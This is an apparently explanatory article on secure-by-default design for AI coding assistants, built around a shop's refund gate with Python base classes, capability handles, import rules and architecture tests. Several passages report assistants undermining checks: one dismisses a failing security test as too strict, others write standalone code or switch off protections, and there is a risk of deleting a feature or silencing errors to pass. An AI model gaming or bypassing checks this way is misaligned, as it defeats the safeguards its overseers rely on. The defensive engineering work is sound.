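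Even after the agents were filing their permits properly, a change with a valid permit and passing tests made every page of the app blank during a concert. The tests had covered only the loading screen. Reverting the change through a pull request would have meant waiting for the permit check and the other tests, so Meiklejohn restored an older version directly on the hosting service.

This is one developer's account of one project, and the developer doesn't report how often agents followed the rule. The account does show that turning a rule into a program isn't enough if running the program is optional. The blank pages were a different problem. The permit proved that the tests had passed, but the tests didn't check whether the app worked.

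### One edit in a hundred

An assistant that follows a rule in almost every edit will probably still break it at least once over many edits. Suppose the shop's assistant makes 100 edits in a year that could reach the payment client, and each has a 99% chance of following the refund rule. If the edits are independent, the chance that all 100 go through the gate is about 37%. At 78%, the best rate any model reached in Tsuchida and colleagues' experiment, the chance that even ten edits all do so is about 8%.

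The shop's instruction file should make bypasses rarer and show the assistant which function to call. To guarantee that no refund skips the gate, the shop needs a control that rejects the code or blocks the payment when the assistant doesn't follow the file.

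## How does a secure-by-default base class prevent a bypass?

In the shop's original design, every tool had to call the policy gate itself, so anyone writing a new tool could leave the call out. The shop can instead put the call in code that all the tools share. A new tool then contains only its own logic, and the shared code calls the gate before running it. This design is *secure by default*, meaning that code is protected unless someone takes an explicit step to weaken the protection.

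### Inheritance and the template method

In languages such as Python and Java, programmers group related functions, called methods, into classes. A class can inherit all the methods of another class, called its base class. The inheriting class, or subclass, can also add new methods or override inherited ones, which means replacing them with its own versions.

Suppose a base class `Report` has a method `print_out` that prints a header, calls a method `body`, and then prints the page numbers. `Report` leaves `body` empty. `SalesReport` and `StockReport` inherit from `Report`, and each supplies its own `body`. Whoever writes `StockReport` can't forget the page numbers or put them in the wrong place, because the order of the steps is set in `print_out`, which they don't change. In this pattern, called the *template method*, the base class fixes the order of the steps and each subclass fills in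 one.

Some agent frameworks already rely on inheritance. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one in which a complete agent is a single Python class that inherits from a class called `Agent`. The paper argues that coding agents can understand such programs directly because they resemble the code language models learned from.

### The refund tool, rewritten

The shop could write a base class called `Tool` and have every tool inherit from it:

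```python
# policy/gate.py
def decide(permission, order_id, amount):
    if permission != "refund":
        return "refuse"
    if amount > 200:
        hold_for_human(order_id, amount)
        return "hold"
    return "approve"

# tools/base.py
class Tool:
    permission = None  # each tool has to name one

    def run(self, requests):
        results = []
        for order_id, amount in requests:
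            verdict = gate.decide(self.permission, order_id, amount)
            log.record(self.permission, order_id, amount, verdict)
            if verdict == "approve":
                results.append(self._perform(order_id, amount))
            else:
                results.append(verdict)
        return results

# tools/bulk_refund.py (written by the coding assistant)
class BulkRefund(Tool):
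    permission = "refund"

    def _perform(self, order_id, amount):
        return client.refund(order_id, amount)
```

The harness calls the template method, `run`. The underscore in `_perform` is a Python convention meaning that outside code shouldn't call the method.

When the deployed agent requests refunds of $150, $180 and $900, `run` handles them one at a time. The gate approves the $150 and $180 refunds, and for each one `run` logs the decision and then calls `_perform`, which pays the refund. The gate puts the $900 refund in the queue for a human and returns "hold", so `run` logs that and doesn't call `_perform`. The shop has paid $330 and has three log entries, as with the old refund tool.

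The assistant could have written `BulkRefund` without opening `gate.py`. The assistant's original test for the bulk refund would now fail. `run` calls `log.record` before it reaches the payment, so if the log server is down and the call raises an error, `run` stops before paying.

### When something is missing

If someone forgets the `permission` line when writing a new tool, the tool inherits the value `None`, and the gate refuses every request to use it. The first person who tries the tool will notice the refusal.

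The shop has to decide how `run` should report a refusal. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), a technical report from Google's security engineers, compares stopping the program, raising an exception (an error that interrupts the current operation), and returning an error for the caller to handle. A held refund is a normal event, so `run` can return a value, and the agent can tell the customer that someone will look into it. A missing permission is a programming mistake, so `run` should probably raise an exception. Kern recommends that the error for a blocked operation point to the safe alternative, so that programmers get the guidance when they need it. Coding assistants read error messages too, so the message could also explain the refund rule to an assistant that had lost track of the instruction file.

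A missing argument should also make the call fail. OpenClaw's approval function skipped its check when a caller left out an optional argument. `decide` has no optional arguments, so in Python a call without the amount fails when it runs, and a compiled language would normally reject it earlier. But an assistant may respond to the error by supplying whatever value makes it go away. OpenClaw's plugin code did something similar: the gateway required a client, so the code created one with administrator rights. It is safer for the base class to get facts such as the requester's identity from the session, so that tool authors never have to supply them.

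### A handle that pays one refund

`BulkRefund` still has a weakness. Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to refund the $12 shipping fee as well, and the assistant changes one line:

```python
    def _perform(self, order_id, amount):
        return client.refund(order_id, amount + 12)
```

For a $195 refund, the gate approves $195 and the log shows $195, but the shop pays $207, which is above the limit. The base class called the gate at the right time, but the tool issued a larger refund than it had declared.

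This is possible because `_perform` can use the whole payment client, which will pay any amount to anyone. The shop can replace the client with an object that pays only the refund the gate has approved:

```python
# policy/gate.py
class ApprovedRefund:
    def __init__(self, order_id, amount):
        self._order_id = order_id
        self._amount = amount
        self._used = False

    def pay(self):
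        if self._used:
            raise RuntimeError("This approval has already been used.")
        self._used = True
        return client.refund(self._order_id, self._amount)

# tools/bulk_refund.py
class BulkRefund(Tool):
    permission = "refund"

    def _perform(self, approved):
        return approved.pay()
```

The gate now returns an `ApprovedRefund` instead of the word "approve", and `run` passes it to `_perform`. Because `pay` takes no amount, there is nowhere to add the $12. To include shipping, an assistant has to add it before the request reaches `run`, and then the gate checks the $207 total and holds the refund. Each `ApprovedRefund` also works only once, so a loop can't accidentally pay the same refund twice.

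Computer scientists call such an object a *capability*, a value that carries the permission to do something. Code can do only what the capabilities it holds allow. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to restrict deployed agents that act by writing short programs in the language Scala. The compiler works out which capabilities each part of a program could use and rejects the program if, for example, the part that reads a secret could also write to a file. It also rejects code that would keep a capability beyond its permitted lifetime. *LACUNA* (2026) builds on the same feature of Scala, so code that an agent generates where no network capability is available can't send out the files it reads.

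Python has no such compiler. A tool could set `approved._amount = 207`, since the underscore is only a convention, or it could import the payment client directly, as the original `bulk_refund` did. Moving the client into the gate's own module would help with the second problem, because the import on the first line of the old `bulk_refund` would then fail.

The handle also can't fix a gap in the gate's rule. The `refund_in_full` function that split a $900 refund into five payments could instead request five approvals. To catch this, the gate would have to add up the refunds for each order, but the shop would need to make that change in only one place.

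### Exemptions that someone can find

Some tools don't need approval. A tool that looks up the shop's opening hours would be useless if the gate refused it, so the base class needs a way to exempt it:

```python
class OpeningHours(Tool):
    exempt_from_gate = "reads public information, moves no money"
```

For a tool with this exemption line, `run` would skip the gate and call `_perform` without a payment handle. If an assistant exempted a refund tool by mistake, the tool would therefore have no handle for issuing refunds.

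Anyone can search the repository for `exempt_from_gate` to find every exception and the reason for it. Unlike the missing call in the original `bulk_refund`, an exemption also shows up in a diff, where a reviewer can question it.

Kern describes how Google keeps its exceptions in a central list. A module must be on the list to use a dangerous operation directly, and the experts who manage the list review each module before adding it. Kern advises them to read the whole module, since code far from the dangerous call can affect whether the call is safe. In a small repository, a text search before each submission can replace Google's tooling.

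### Google's experience

Kern calls a function like `client.refund` a *risky operation*. It is safe only under some condition, in this case that the gate has approved the refund, and the programmer who calls it has to make sure the condition holds. A function that calls a risky operation without ensuring the condition becomes risky itself, and so do the functions that call it. Eventually nobody can tell whether one file is safe without knowing the rest of the program. The remedy is a *safe abstraction*, a module that guarantees the condition internally so that its callers don't have to.

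Google's protection against SQL injection works this way. Programs send queries to a database as text, and an attacker can change a query's meaning if the program pastes user input into it. Google's database library therefore accepts a query only as a `TrustedSqlString`, which programmers can build only from text in the program's own source code. They must pass user input separately, as a value that the database never interprets as a command. Pasting user input into the query causes a type error. `ApprovedRefund` protects the shop in the same way, provided that only the gate creates one.

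Hundreds of Google applications use these database libraries, and according to Kern, nobody has reported an SQL injection flaw in any of them for more than a decade. Google applied the same approach to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs malicious code in another user's browser. Hundreds of complex web applications built on its hardened frameworks now together average less than one such report per year. Google Photos, which used the frameworks from the start, has never had one. A small team maintains the libraries for thousands of developers.

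These are Google's own figures, and they count only the flaws that people found and reported. They also lack a comparison group, although a decade without a report from so many applications would be hard to explain by luck. The libraries produced these results together with automated checks that reject direct use of risky operations. Google's *Secure by Design* likewise lists safe coding as one of three critical components of a high-assurance web framework.

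The shop also has to write its own gate, because the $200 limit is specific to its business. The rule against SQL injection is the same for every company, so one library can serve hundreds of applications.

Kern cautions that the approach protects against developers' honest mistakes. A determined programmer could still build a `TrustedSqlString` from user input by looking up each character in a table of approved ones. Kern says this hasn't been a significant problem at Google because trusted developers can see that such code is inappropriate. Coding assistants may be less reliable. Kimi-K3, described earlier, dismissed a failing security test as too strict and continued. An assistant that treats a type error as an obstacle to its task might write such a table, so a team using assistants may get somewhat worse results than Google did.

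### Login by default in web frameworks

Web frameworks have made a similar change to login checks. In Django, a Python framework, programmers traditionally protected a page by writing `@login_required` above the function that produces it. If they forgot the line, the page was public.

Django 5.1 added `LoginRequiredMiddleware`. Middleware is code that the framework runs on every request before the request reaches a view. `LoginRequiredMiddleware` sends every logged-out visitor to a login page, according to Django's *Improved LoginRequiredMiddleware documentation*. To make a page public, a programmer has to write `@login_not_required` above its view. The implementation of `@login_not_required` quoted in the forum thread *Add a Setting to Exempt URLs in `LoginRequiredMiddleware`* is a single line that sets the view's `login_required` value to false. Django also reports a configuration error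 if the middleware that identifies the user isn't listed before `LoginRequiredMiddleware`.

According to the mailing-list discussion *Django 5.1* (2024), a project has to turn on this protection by adding the middleware to its settings, and Django is unlikely ever to add it automatically because an upgrade would then put public sites behind a login page. A team that added a refuse-by-default base class to an existing agent would have the same problem, because every tool that doesn't yet declare a permission would stop working.

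The stricter default also breaks some features that used to work. In *Guidance on `login_not_required` for third-party views*, the maintainer of an add-on library describes a bug report that the middleware had broken the library's webhooks (addresses that other services call automatically). The maintainer wasn't sure whether the library should exempt them from the login requirement or leave that to each site's developers. If the library does, the webhooks keep working, but a site's developers may never learn that part of their site is accessible without a login.

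In *Add a LOGIN_REQUIRED_URLS_EXCEPTIONS for LoginRequiredMiddleware*, another user, levimoore, asked for a central list of exempt URLs for use with such libraries, but Django's developers declined. Deleting a view also deletes an exemption written next to it, but can leave an outdated entry in a separate list. However, a central list is easier to review, and marking exemptions in an outside library's code may be awkward.

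Ruby on Rails comes closer to the shop's design because it uses inheritance. The login system that Rails 8 can generate puts the login check in `ApplicationController`, the base class for most request handlers, and a public handler must call `allow_unauthenticated_access`. In Java, adding Spring Security to a Spring Boot application makes every address require a login by default.

A login requirement is only a minimum, since it is the same for every page. It wouldn't have protected the patient records in OpenEMR, where the attacker was logged in but lacked the right permission. In the shop's tools, the `permission` line sets the requirement that varies from tool to tool. If an assistant declares the wrong permission, the gate doesn't issue a refund handle, and the tool can't pay the refund.

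### What the assistant no longer has to know

Most attempts to make assistants write secure code involve giving them knowledge they lack. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* recommends doing this with instruction files, and using scans and reviews to catch any remaining problems.

*PRECEPT* (2026) shows how hard it is to supply that knowledge in general form. The system builds a library of security principles from an assistant's past mistakes. On self-contained tasks, between 81.3% and 98.5% of the working code that Codex wrote was secure. On 184 feature requests from 101 real Python projects, the figure was between 10.5% and 13.5%. No library of principles made a significant difference there, though the experiment could detect only large effects. The paper's explanation is that securing code in a repository requires knowing the project.

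With the base class, the assistant needs to know much less about the project. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, assistants usually missed the relevant safeguard, but they came across an insecure example in 43% to 51% of the runs where the project contained one. An assistant that searches the repaired shop for refund code will find a tool that inherits from `Tool`. If it copies that tool, it copies the protection too, so the copying habit that Sun and colleagues found so damaging in insecure code would help the shop.

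The base class also prevents two mistakes that assistants make after they have found the safeguard. An assistant can't leave out the call to the gate, because that call isn't in the code it writes, and it can't put the call after the payment, because `run` fixes the order.

The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) attributes insecure code partly to how models generate it, which favors code that runs and does what the request literally asks. In the shop's new design, the easiest working code to write is a short subclass that goes through the gate.

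### Has anyone tested this with coding assistants?

No published experiment appears to have compared how often coding assistants bypass controls on the same tasks with and without a security base class. The case for the design rests on how it works, on Google's record, and on a few studies of related questions.

The closest of these is *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* by Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026). They gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without, and told them security would count. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. Java checks the server's certificate automatically unless the programmer replaces the check. But the program must also confirm that the certificate belongs to the intended server, which took extra code in this task.

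| Protection | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate check (on by default) | 21 of 22 kept it | 20 of 22 kept it |
| Server name check (needs extra code) | 0 of 22 added it | 0 of 22 added it |

The difference between the two rows is very large, with or without AI. The default may not explain all of it, because developers may have known less about the second check. The default was also easy to keep, because the researchers had installed the server's certificate on every machine in advance, so the automatic check never caused problems. Programmers are more tempted to switch off a check when it produces errors they don't understand. Copilot ran GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

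The same task shows that people also accept weak defaults. With Copilot, 18 of the 22 developers either chose an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify one, which may leave the connection using an insecure version. When the researchers asked Copilot to review the code, it corrected 13 of the 14 cases they could retest, but added the server name check in only 42% of cases.

The evidence for limited handles comes from deployed agents. Odersky and colleagues ran two models through 131 trials each, using hostile text or a dishonest user to try to extract secrets. When the type system protected the secrets, neither model leaked any. Without that protection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The restrictions had little effect on performance. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better when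 they wrote checked Scala programs than when they called tools in the usual way. On a set of software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 did slightly worse, fixing 41.7% instead of 43.3%. The agents sometimes wrote code that the compiler rejected, but they usually corrected it within one or two attempts. These agents wrote short programs to carry out their own tasks and didn't edit a repository, but the results suggest that models can work within strict limits on what their code may touch.

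A framework prevents only the mistakes that its developers designed it to prevent. In *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025), models wrote Chrome extensions, which have their own framework and security rules, and even advanced models introduced vulnerabilities in 18% to 50% of scenarios. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) asked several models how to set up a login with Spring Security. All of them produced a working configuration, but the security details varied, and the paper advises developers to check whether the model has switched off a default protection.

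### When the base class causes the problem

Because the check is in one place, a mistake there affects every tool. If someone edits `run` and moves the payment above the call to the gate, all the tools lose their protection.

A sensible change to the base class can also have unexpected effects in a subclass, which programmers call the *fragile base class problem*. Suppose an engineer makes `run` call a new fraud check method named `_is_valid`. An older tool that refunds gift cards already has a method with that name, which only checks that the card number has 16 digits. When both classes define the same method, Python uses the subclass's version. Gift card refunds therefore skip the fraud check, even though nobody edited the gift card tool and the diff shows only a reasonable addition to the base class.

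The shop could avoid this by putting the fraud check in the gate, where no subclass can override it by accident. Python also offers some protection for names that begin with two underscores. It adds the class's name to them, so an `__is_valid` method in `Tool` wouldn't clash with one in the gift card tool.

A subclass can also override `run` itself, which removes the gate unless the new method calls the original. Its author has to remember to make that call, the kind of step the base class was supposed to make unnecessary. Such overrides may become more common as AI systems do more of the design of harnesses. In *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026), an AI agent improves a harness by writing subclasses that can change its tools and how it controls execution.

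Inheritance can become rigid too. Suppose the shop wants a tool for exchanges that refunds one item and charges the customer for another. `Tool` allows only one permission and one step, so the author has to override `run` or add another class between `Tool` and the new one. After a few such additions, a reader has to open four or five files to find out what happens when the harness calls `run`. Assistants may also struggle with this. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) cites experiments by Dente and colleagues in reporting that architectural rules involving complex object-oriented state substantially raise agents' failure rates. A single base class with one short method is much simpler, and the shop would benefit from keeping it that simple.

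### Wrapping instead of inheriting

A common alternative to inheritance is *composition*, which means building a program from separate parts that call or contain one another. The shop could make each tool an ordinary function and put the check in the part of the harness that receives the model's requests:

```python
# tools/refund.py
def refund(approved):
    return approved.pay()

# harness/dispatch.py
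def call_tool(name, order_id, amount):
    tool, permission = TOOLS[name]
    verdict = gate.decide(permission, order_id, amount)
    log.record(permission, order_id, amount, verdict)
    if isinstance(verdict, ApprovedRefund):
        return tool(verdict)
    return verdict
```

Django's middleware works roughly this way. The check covers every tool the model can call, including one written by someone who doesn't know what a base class is. The tools inherit nothing, so they can't accidentally override part of the check. The exchange tool is also easier to write because a function can take two handles, one for the refund and one for the charge, although `call_tool` would need a way to request both.

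If programmers have to wrap each tool separately, they can forget to do it, just as they could forget `@login_required`. A check in `call_tool` avoids that, but it covers only requests that arrive through `call_tool`. A nightly job that retries failed refunds might call the tools directly and skip the check. The WebSocket connections in DryRun's racing games were a similar gap. With the base class, the check is part of the tool, so the job would still go through it whenever it called `run`.

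The limited handle narrows this difference. A nightly job that calls `refund` directly has to supply an `ApprovedRefund`, and the proper way to get one is through the gate. For a new agent, a check in `call_tool` and limited handles are probably the simpler choice. A base class makes more sense where many parts of the program call the tools, or where the framework already uses inheritance. In both designs, an assistant can still write a file that builds its own connection to the payment company without using the shared code.

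## How can every component be made to use the base class?

A base class protects only the code that inherits from it, and nothing in Python makes a new file inherit from anything. Suppose the shop has adopted the `Tool` class, and an engineer asks the coding assistant for faster refunds. The assistant could write any of these, each in a file that starts with `from payments import client`:

```python
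# tools/instant_refund.py (inherits, but replaces the protected method)
class InstantRefund(Tool):
    permission = "refund"

    def run(self, requests):
        return [client.refund(order_id, amount) for order_id, amount in requests]

# tools/bulk_refund.py (doesn't inherit)
def bulk_refund(refunds):
    return [client.refund(order_id, amount) for order_id, amount in refunds]

# jobs/retry_refunds.py (a nightly job, not a tool)
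def retry_failed(refunds):
    for order_id, amount in refunds:
        client.refund(order_id, amount)
```

All three pay refunds without the gate. To stop them, the shop needs *enforced inheritance*, meaning any mechanism that blocks a component from being loaded, merged or run unless it derives from the approved base class. Python has no single feature that does this, but several partial ones together come close. A type checker can examine the file while the assistant is still writing it, a hook in the base class runs when Python first loads the file, a registry acts when the harness starts, and an import rule usually runs when the assistant submits its pull request.

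### Final methods

The shop can write `@final` above the `run` method in `Tool`. A type checker such as mypy then reports an error in `InstantRefund`, because a subclass may not override a final method.

Python ignores the `final` mark at run time, so if nobody runs the type checker, Python loads `InstantRefund` and the shop pays. *PEP 591* (Sullivan and Levkivskyi, 2019), the proposal that added `final` to Python, explains that this is consistent with the rest of Python's typing module, which doesn't enforce its rules at run time either. For projects that want checks both before and during a run, it suggests loading a different version of `final` from a separate package when the program runs.

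A team can also mark a whole class as final, which forbids inheriting from it. The shop might do this with its finished refund tool so that nobody builds a variant on top of it. But `final` doesn't affect `bulk_refund` or the nightly job, which don't inherit from anything.

### A hook that runs for every subclass

Python can enforce the same rule itself. If a class defines a method called `__init_subclass__`, Python calls it whenever someone defines a subclass:

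```python
# tools/base.py
class Tool:
    def __init_subclass__(cls, **kwargs):
        super().__init_subclass__(**kwargs)
        if cls.run is not Tool.run:
            raise TypeError(
                f"{cls.__name__} must not replace run(). "
                "Put the tool's own logic in _perform().")
```

Python calls this hook when it reaches the definition of `InstantRefund`, and the hook raises the error because the class has its own `run`. The assistant would see the message the first time it ran its own tests. The hook looks up `run` the way Python would when calling it, so it also rejects a class that inherits a different `run` from a second parent. The shop could also have the hook check that each tool declares a permission or an exemption. The gate already refuses requests from a tool that declares neither, but the hook would report the mistake before anyone tried to use the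 tool.

Code can bypass the hook by replacing `run` after Python has created the class. A subclass can also define its own `__init_subclass__` without calling the original, and classes that inherit from that subclass then skip the check. In *PEP 487*, the proposal that introduced the hook, Teichmann (2015) describes forgetting this kind of call as a common mistake.

A larger gap is that Python runs the hook only for subclasses of the class that defines it. `bulk_refund` isn't a subclass of `Tool`, so the hook never runs for it.

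### A registry that refuses other tools

The harness decides which tools the model can call, so it can also insist on what a tool must be:

```python
# harness/registry.py
TOOLS = {}

def register(tool):
    if not isinstance(tool, type) or not issubclass(tool, Tool):
        raise TypeError(f"{tool.__name__} must inherit from tools.base.Tool.")
    TOOLS[tool.__name__] = tool()
```

If the model can call only functions registered in `TOOLS`, it can't call `bulk_refund`, because the harness raises an error when someone tries to register that function.

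Teichmann describes a variant for plugin systems in which the base class uses `__init_subclass__` to add each new subclass to the list automatically, so programmers can't forget to register a tool. But a tool that doesn't inherit from the base class is missing from the list without any error. An assistant might spend a while looking for the cause, so explicit registration seems better here.

The registry checks only whether a tool inherits from `Tool`. `InstantRefund` does, so the registry would accept it if the hook hadn't already stopped it. As a further precaution, the harness can call `Tool.run(tool, requests)` instead of `tool.run(requests)`, so that Python uses the base class's `run` even if the tool overrides it.

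The nightly job still bypasses the registry because it imports the payment client directly. Another tool could import `bulk_refund` and call it directly too.

### Import rules and architecture tests

All three files have the same first line, `from payments import client`. A rule about that import covers all of them, whether or not they are related to `Tool`.

Import Linter is a free tool that reads the imports in a Python project, works out which module depends on which, and compares the result with rules in a settings file. One type of rule, which Import Linter's *Protected modules* describes, lets only the modules on a list import a given module directly:

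```ini
[importlinter]
root_packages =
    payments
    policy
    tools
    jobs

[importlinter:contract:payment-client]
name = Only the gate may import the payment client
type = protected
protected_modules =
    payments.client
allowed_importers =
    policy.gate
```

This rule rejects `InstantRefund`, `bulk_refund` and the nightly job without running any of them. It also blocks imports by default, so a new file can't import the client until someone adds it to the list.

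An assistant that has just read the error "Only the gate may import the payment client" might try this:

```python
from policy.gate import client
```

The line works because `gate.py` has imported the client, and other files can access any name in a Python module. Import Linter permits it because the tool is allowed to depend on the gate. An import rule checks only which modules import which, not how the code uses a module after importing it.

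The shop can close this route with an architecture test, an automated test of the code's structure instead of its output:

```python
# tests/test_architecture.py
def test_nobody_borrows_the_client_from_the_gate():
    for folder in ("tools", "jobs"):
        for path in Path(folder).rglob("*.py"):
            for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
                if isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom) and node.module == "policy.gate":
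                    names = [item.name for item in node.names]
                    assert "client" not in names, (
                        f"{path} takes the payment client from the gate. "
                        "Inherit from Tool and call approved.pay() instead.")
```

The test parses each file and looks for that one import. It would miss `gate.client.refund(...)` unless a few more lines were added to catch it. This kind of test also can't reliably find code that builds the module's name as text while the program runs. Neither check covers files outside the folders and packages that the shop listed.

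A different rule is needed to catch a file that contacts the payment company without using `payments.client`. According to Import Linter's *Contract types*, a "forbidden" rule can cover outside packages and follows indirect imports. The shop could forbid the payment company's own library, and perhaps general-purpose web libraries, everywhere except in `payments`. But the rule would also flag proper refund tools, because they import the payment library indirectly through the base class, the gate and the client, so the shop would have to list the client's import as an exception. Banning web libraries is also inconvenient if other tools need them, for instance to look up a delivery.

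gzkit's *Architectural Enforcement Protocol* (2026) shows how a project comes to want such tests. Its written briefs told AI agents to delegate work to existing modules. The agents wrote standalone versions anyway, and the tests passed. The document proposes a test that parses each file and fails if it doesn't import the module it should delegate to. A required import is weaker evidence than a forbidden one, however, because a file can import the gate and never call it.

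The Java library ArchUnit checks dependencies between packages, classes and layers in compiled code, and programmers write its rules as ordinary unit tests. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus group report, traces the approach to a book by Ford and colleagues, who call such checks "architectural fitness functions".

### Sealed classes

Some languages let developers restrict which classes can inherit from a given class. In Scala, only classes defined in the same file can inherit directly from a *sealed* class, and in Java, developers can list the permitted subclasses. Python has no equivalent. Sullivan and Levkivskyi considered adding one in *PEP 591* but decided it wasn't worth the complexity.

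A sealed class wouldn't solve the shop's main problem, because it stops unapproved classes from inheriting, and the shop wants every tool to inherit. If `Tool` were sealed in Java, an assistant would have to add each new subclass to the permitted list, which a reviewer could notice. Sealing wouldn't affect `bulk_refund`, because it doesn't inherit from `Tool`.

Java's package rules are closer to what the shop needs. If the payment client and the gate are in the same package and the client isn't marked `public`, the compiler rejects ordinary code that refers to the client from any other package. None of the three files would compile unless the assistant put its file in that package.

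### Making the checks compulsory

These checks don't help unless they run, as Meiklejohn found with his permits. Most code-hosting services can run checks on every pull request and block the merge until they pass. The shop would run the type checker, the import rule and the architecture tests this way. It should also start the harness with all its tools loaded, so that the hook and the registry raise their errors before the merge instead of when the deployed agent restarts.

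A team that adds a rule to an old project may find hundreds of existing violations. One solution is to record the old violations and fail only on new ones. Apache Flink, a large data-processing project that uses ArchUnit, does this. Its instructions ask contributors to avoid new violations "at all costs", but also explain how to record one by changing a setting, running the tests again and changing the setting back. Import Linter's documentation describes a similar option, in which adding an offending import to a rule's `ignore_imports` list makes the rule pass. An assistant can follow these steps as easily as a person can, though the addition shows up in the diff.

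Lopopolo's *Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world* (2026) describes how OpenAI used this approach in an internal product of about a million lines, all written by Codex over five months. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work and merged about 1,500 pull requests. Code in each part of the product may depend only on certain layers, in a fixed order, and shared services such as login come in through a single interface called Providers. Custom checks and structural tests, which Codex also wrote, enforce these rules. Lopopolo argues that teams usually postpone such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that coding agents need it from the start.

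The post doesn't report how often Codex broke the rules or what the checks caught. The team also lets as few checks as possible block a merge, because it considers mistakes easy to correct and waiting wasteful. That may be reasonable for an internal product, but the shop can't correct a $900 refund by merging a fix, so its check on the payment client should block merges.

### Turning the instruction file into checks

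Many teams have already written their rules in an instruction file. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a tool that turns this file into checks.

ContextCov first splits the file into separate rules and keeps track of the headings above each one, because "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to the backend's tests. A language model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own. The tool then sorts the rules into four kinds. The examples here come from the instruction file for Microsoft's code editor, VS Code:

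| Kind of rule | Example | What ContextCov does |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Don't run `npm run compile` | Intercepts the command and blocks it |
| Code patterns | Leave out unnecessary parentheses in short functions | Searches the parsed code and reports the line |
| Structure | Files in `workbench/` belong in one of four subfolders | Checks file locations and the graph of imports |
| Design judgement | Don't use another component's storage keys | Asks a language model to review the change, and only warns |

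For the first three kinds, Claude Code writes a short Python program for each rule, and ContextCov confirms that the program runs. Developers can read and edit these programs before using them, and the checks then run without a language model. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks every other package manager throughout the project.

The rule in the shop's instruction file that no other file may import `payments.client` would become a check on the import graph. The instruction "If a task seems to need another route, stop and ask" is about the assistant's conduct, and it is hard to see how a program could check it.

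Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the coding assistant. The tasks predated instruction files, so a language model wrote one for each project from the project's contributor guides and settings. ContextCov then turned these files into 788 checks. The assistant received the instruction file in every condition. In one condition, Claude Opus 4.5 also reviewed each patch against the file and sent back comments. In another, ContextCov sent back the results of its checks. Both kinds of feedback could run for up to five rounds.

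| Condition | Patches that broke no rule | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file alone | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| File and AI critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| File and ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

With ContextCov, there were no violations of the rules about structure or commands. The 35 patches that still broke a rule all contained forbidden code patterns. The paper doesn't report the number of structural violations in the other two conditions, so the tool may have had few to remove.

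The compliance figures are less impressive than they look because they were measured with ContextCov's own checks. The assistant in the last row used those checks to correct its work, and the other two did not have them. When Sharma had the AI critic judge the final patches instead, the results were practically the same: it found no fault with 30.1% of those made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made with the file alone. (The critic's own patches have identical figures under both measures, 151 clean out of 300, so one of the two may be an error.) The checks are also imperfect. People agreed with 82.8% of the 384 violations that the checks reported in the projects' existing code.

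The share of tasks solved is better evidence, because it was measured by the projects' own tests. Assistants solved 13 more tasks with ContextCov than with the file alone. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.031) before any correction for multiple comparisons, and most of it came from Django and SymPy. This at least suggests that strict checks don't stop assistants from fixing bugs, though the average task took 422 seconds instead of 328.

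However, *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding structural requirements to a task, such as particular layers, lowered the share of tests that agents passed by an average of 27 percentage points. ContextCov's rules may have been easier to satisfy because they described what the projects were already doing.

### Why the error message should name the right path

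Both ContextCov and the OpenAI team write error messages that include the fix. A message like this one would suit the shop:

```text
tools/bulk_refund.py imports payments.client, which only policy/gate.py may do.
Make the tool a subclass of Tool (tools/base.py) and pay with approved.pay().
tools/refund.py is an example. Keep the bulk refund feature working.
```

Yu and colleagues showed that coding assistants often fail to find the safeguard they need. The message names the file to read, so the assistant doesn't have to search for it. The message also arrives just after the mistake, before the assistant decides what to write next, whereas the assistant may have read the instruction file an hour and several dozen files earlier. Context Horizon's *Mechanical constraints for agents*, a developer's account of adding such rules to a project, calls this "just-in-time teaching".

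Experiments on other kinds of error message give some support. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), giving a model access to a compiler reduced syntax errors by 75% and references to undefined names by 87%. The paper attributes this to messages that show the line and the problem clearly enough for the model to act on them.

*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested the messages that agents receive when a tool call fails. The wording hardly mattered when the agent had made a simple mistake in the call, such as a wrong format, but it mattered a lot when the agent lacked a permission. Agents told only the cause gave up in at least 89% of trials. They recovered 28% of the time when the message gave the vague advice "Please re-authorize to continue", and 53% of the time when it named the login tool. A bypass is probably more like the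 missing permission, because an assistant told only that its code is "forbidden" can't work out that there is a base class to inherit from.

Wrong advice can reduce recovery. In the same study, removing an unsuitable instruction to run a terminal command raised recovery by 37.5 points on average. The shop therefore has to update the message if it renames `approved.pay()`.

The last sentence of the shop's message guards against the agent deleting the bulk refund, since deletion would satisfy every architectural rule the shop has. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), which studies how coding agents repair violations that tests usually miss, concludes that keeping the feature has to be one of the constraints. The shop should therefore run its feature tests alongside the architecture tests.

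### Rules that structure cannot express

*Theory of Code Space* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents understand a program's architecture, distinguishes three kinds of rule. One module may not import another, a module may use another only through a given interface, or data must pass through validation before it reaches a certain module. Import rules enforce the first kind well and the second fairly well. They can't enforce the third, which is about order, because a tool that makes a payment before calling the gate has the same imports as one that calls the gate first.

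The shop's actual rule is of the third kind, and `run` in the base class, rather than any check, provides most of its protection against steps running in the wrong order. Other rules are about meaning, and an import graph can't show that five refunds of under $200 are really one refund of $900, or that a tool has declared the wrong permission.

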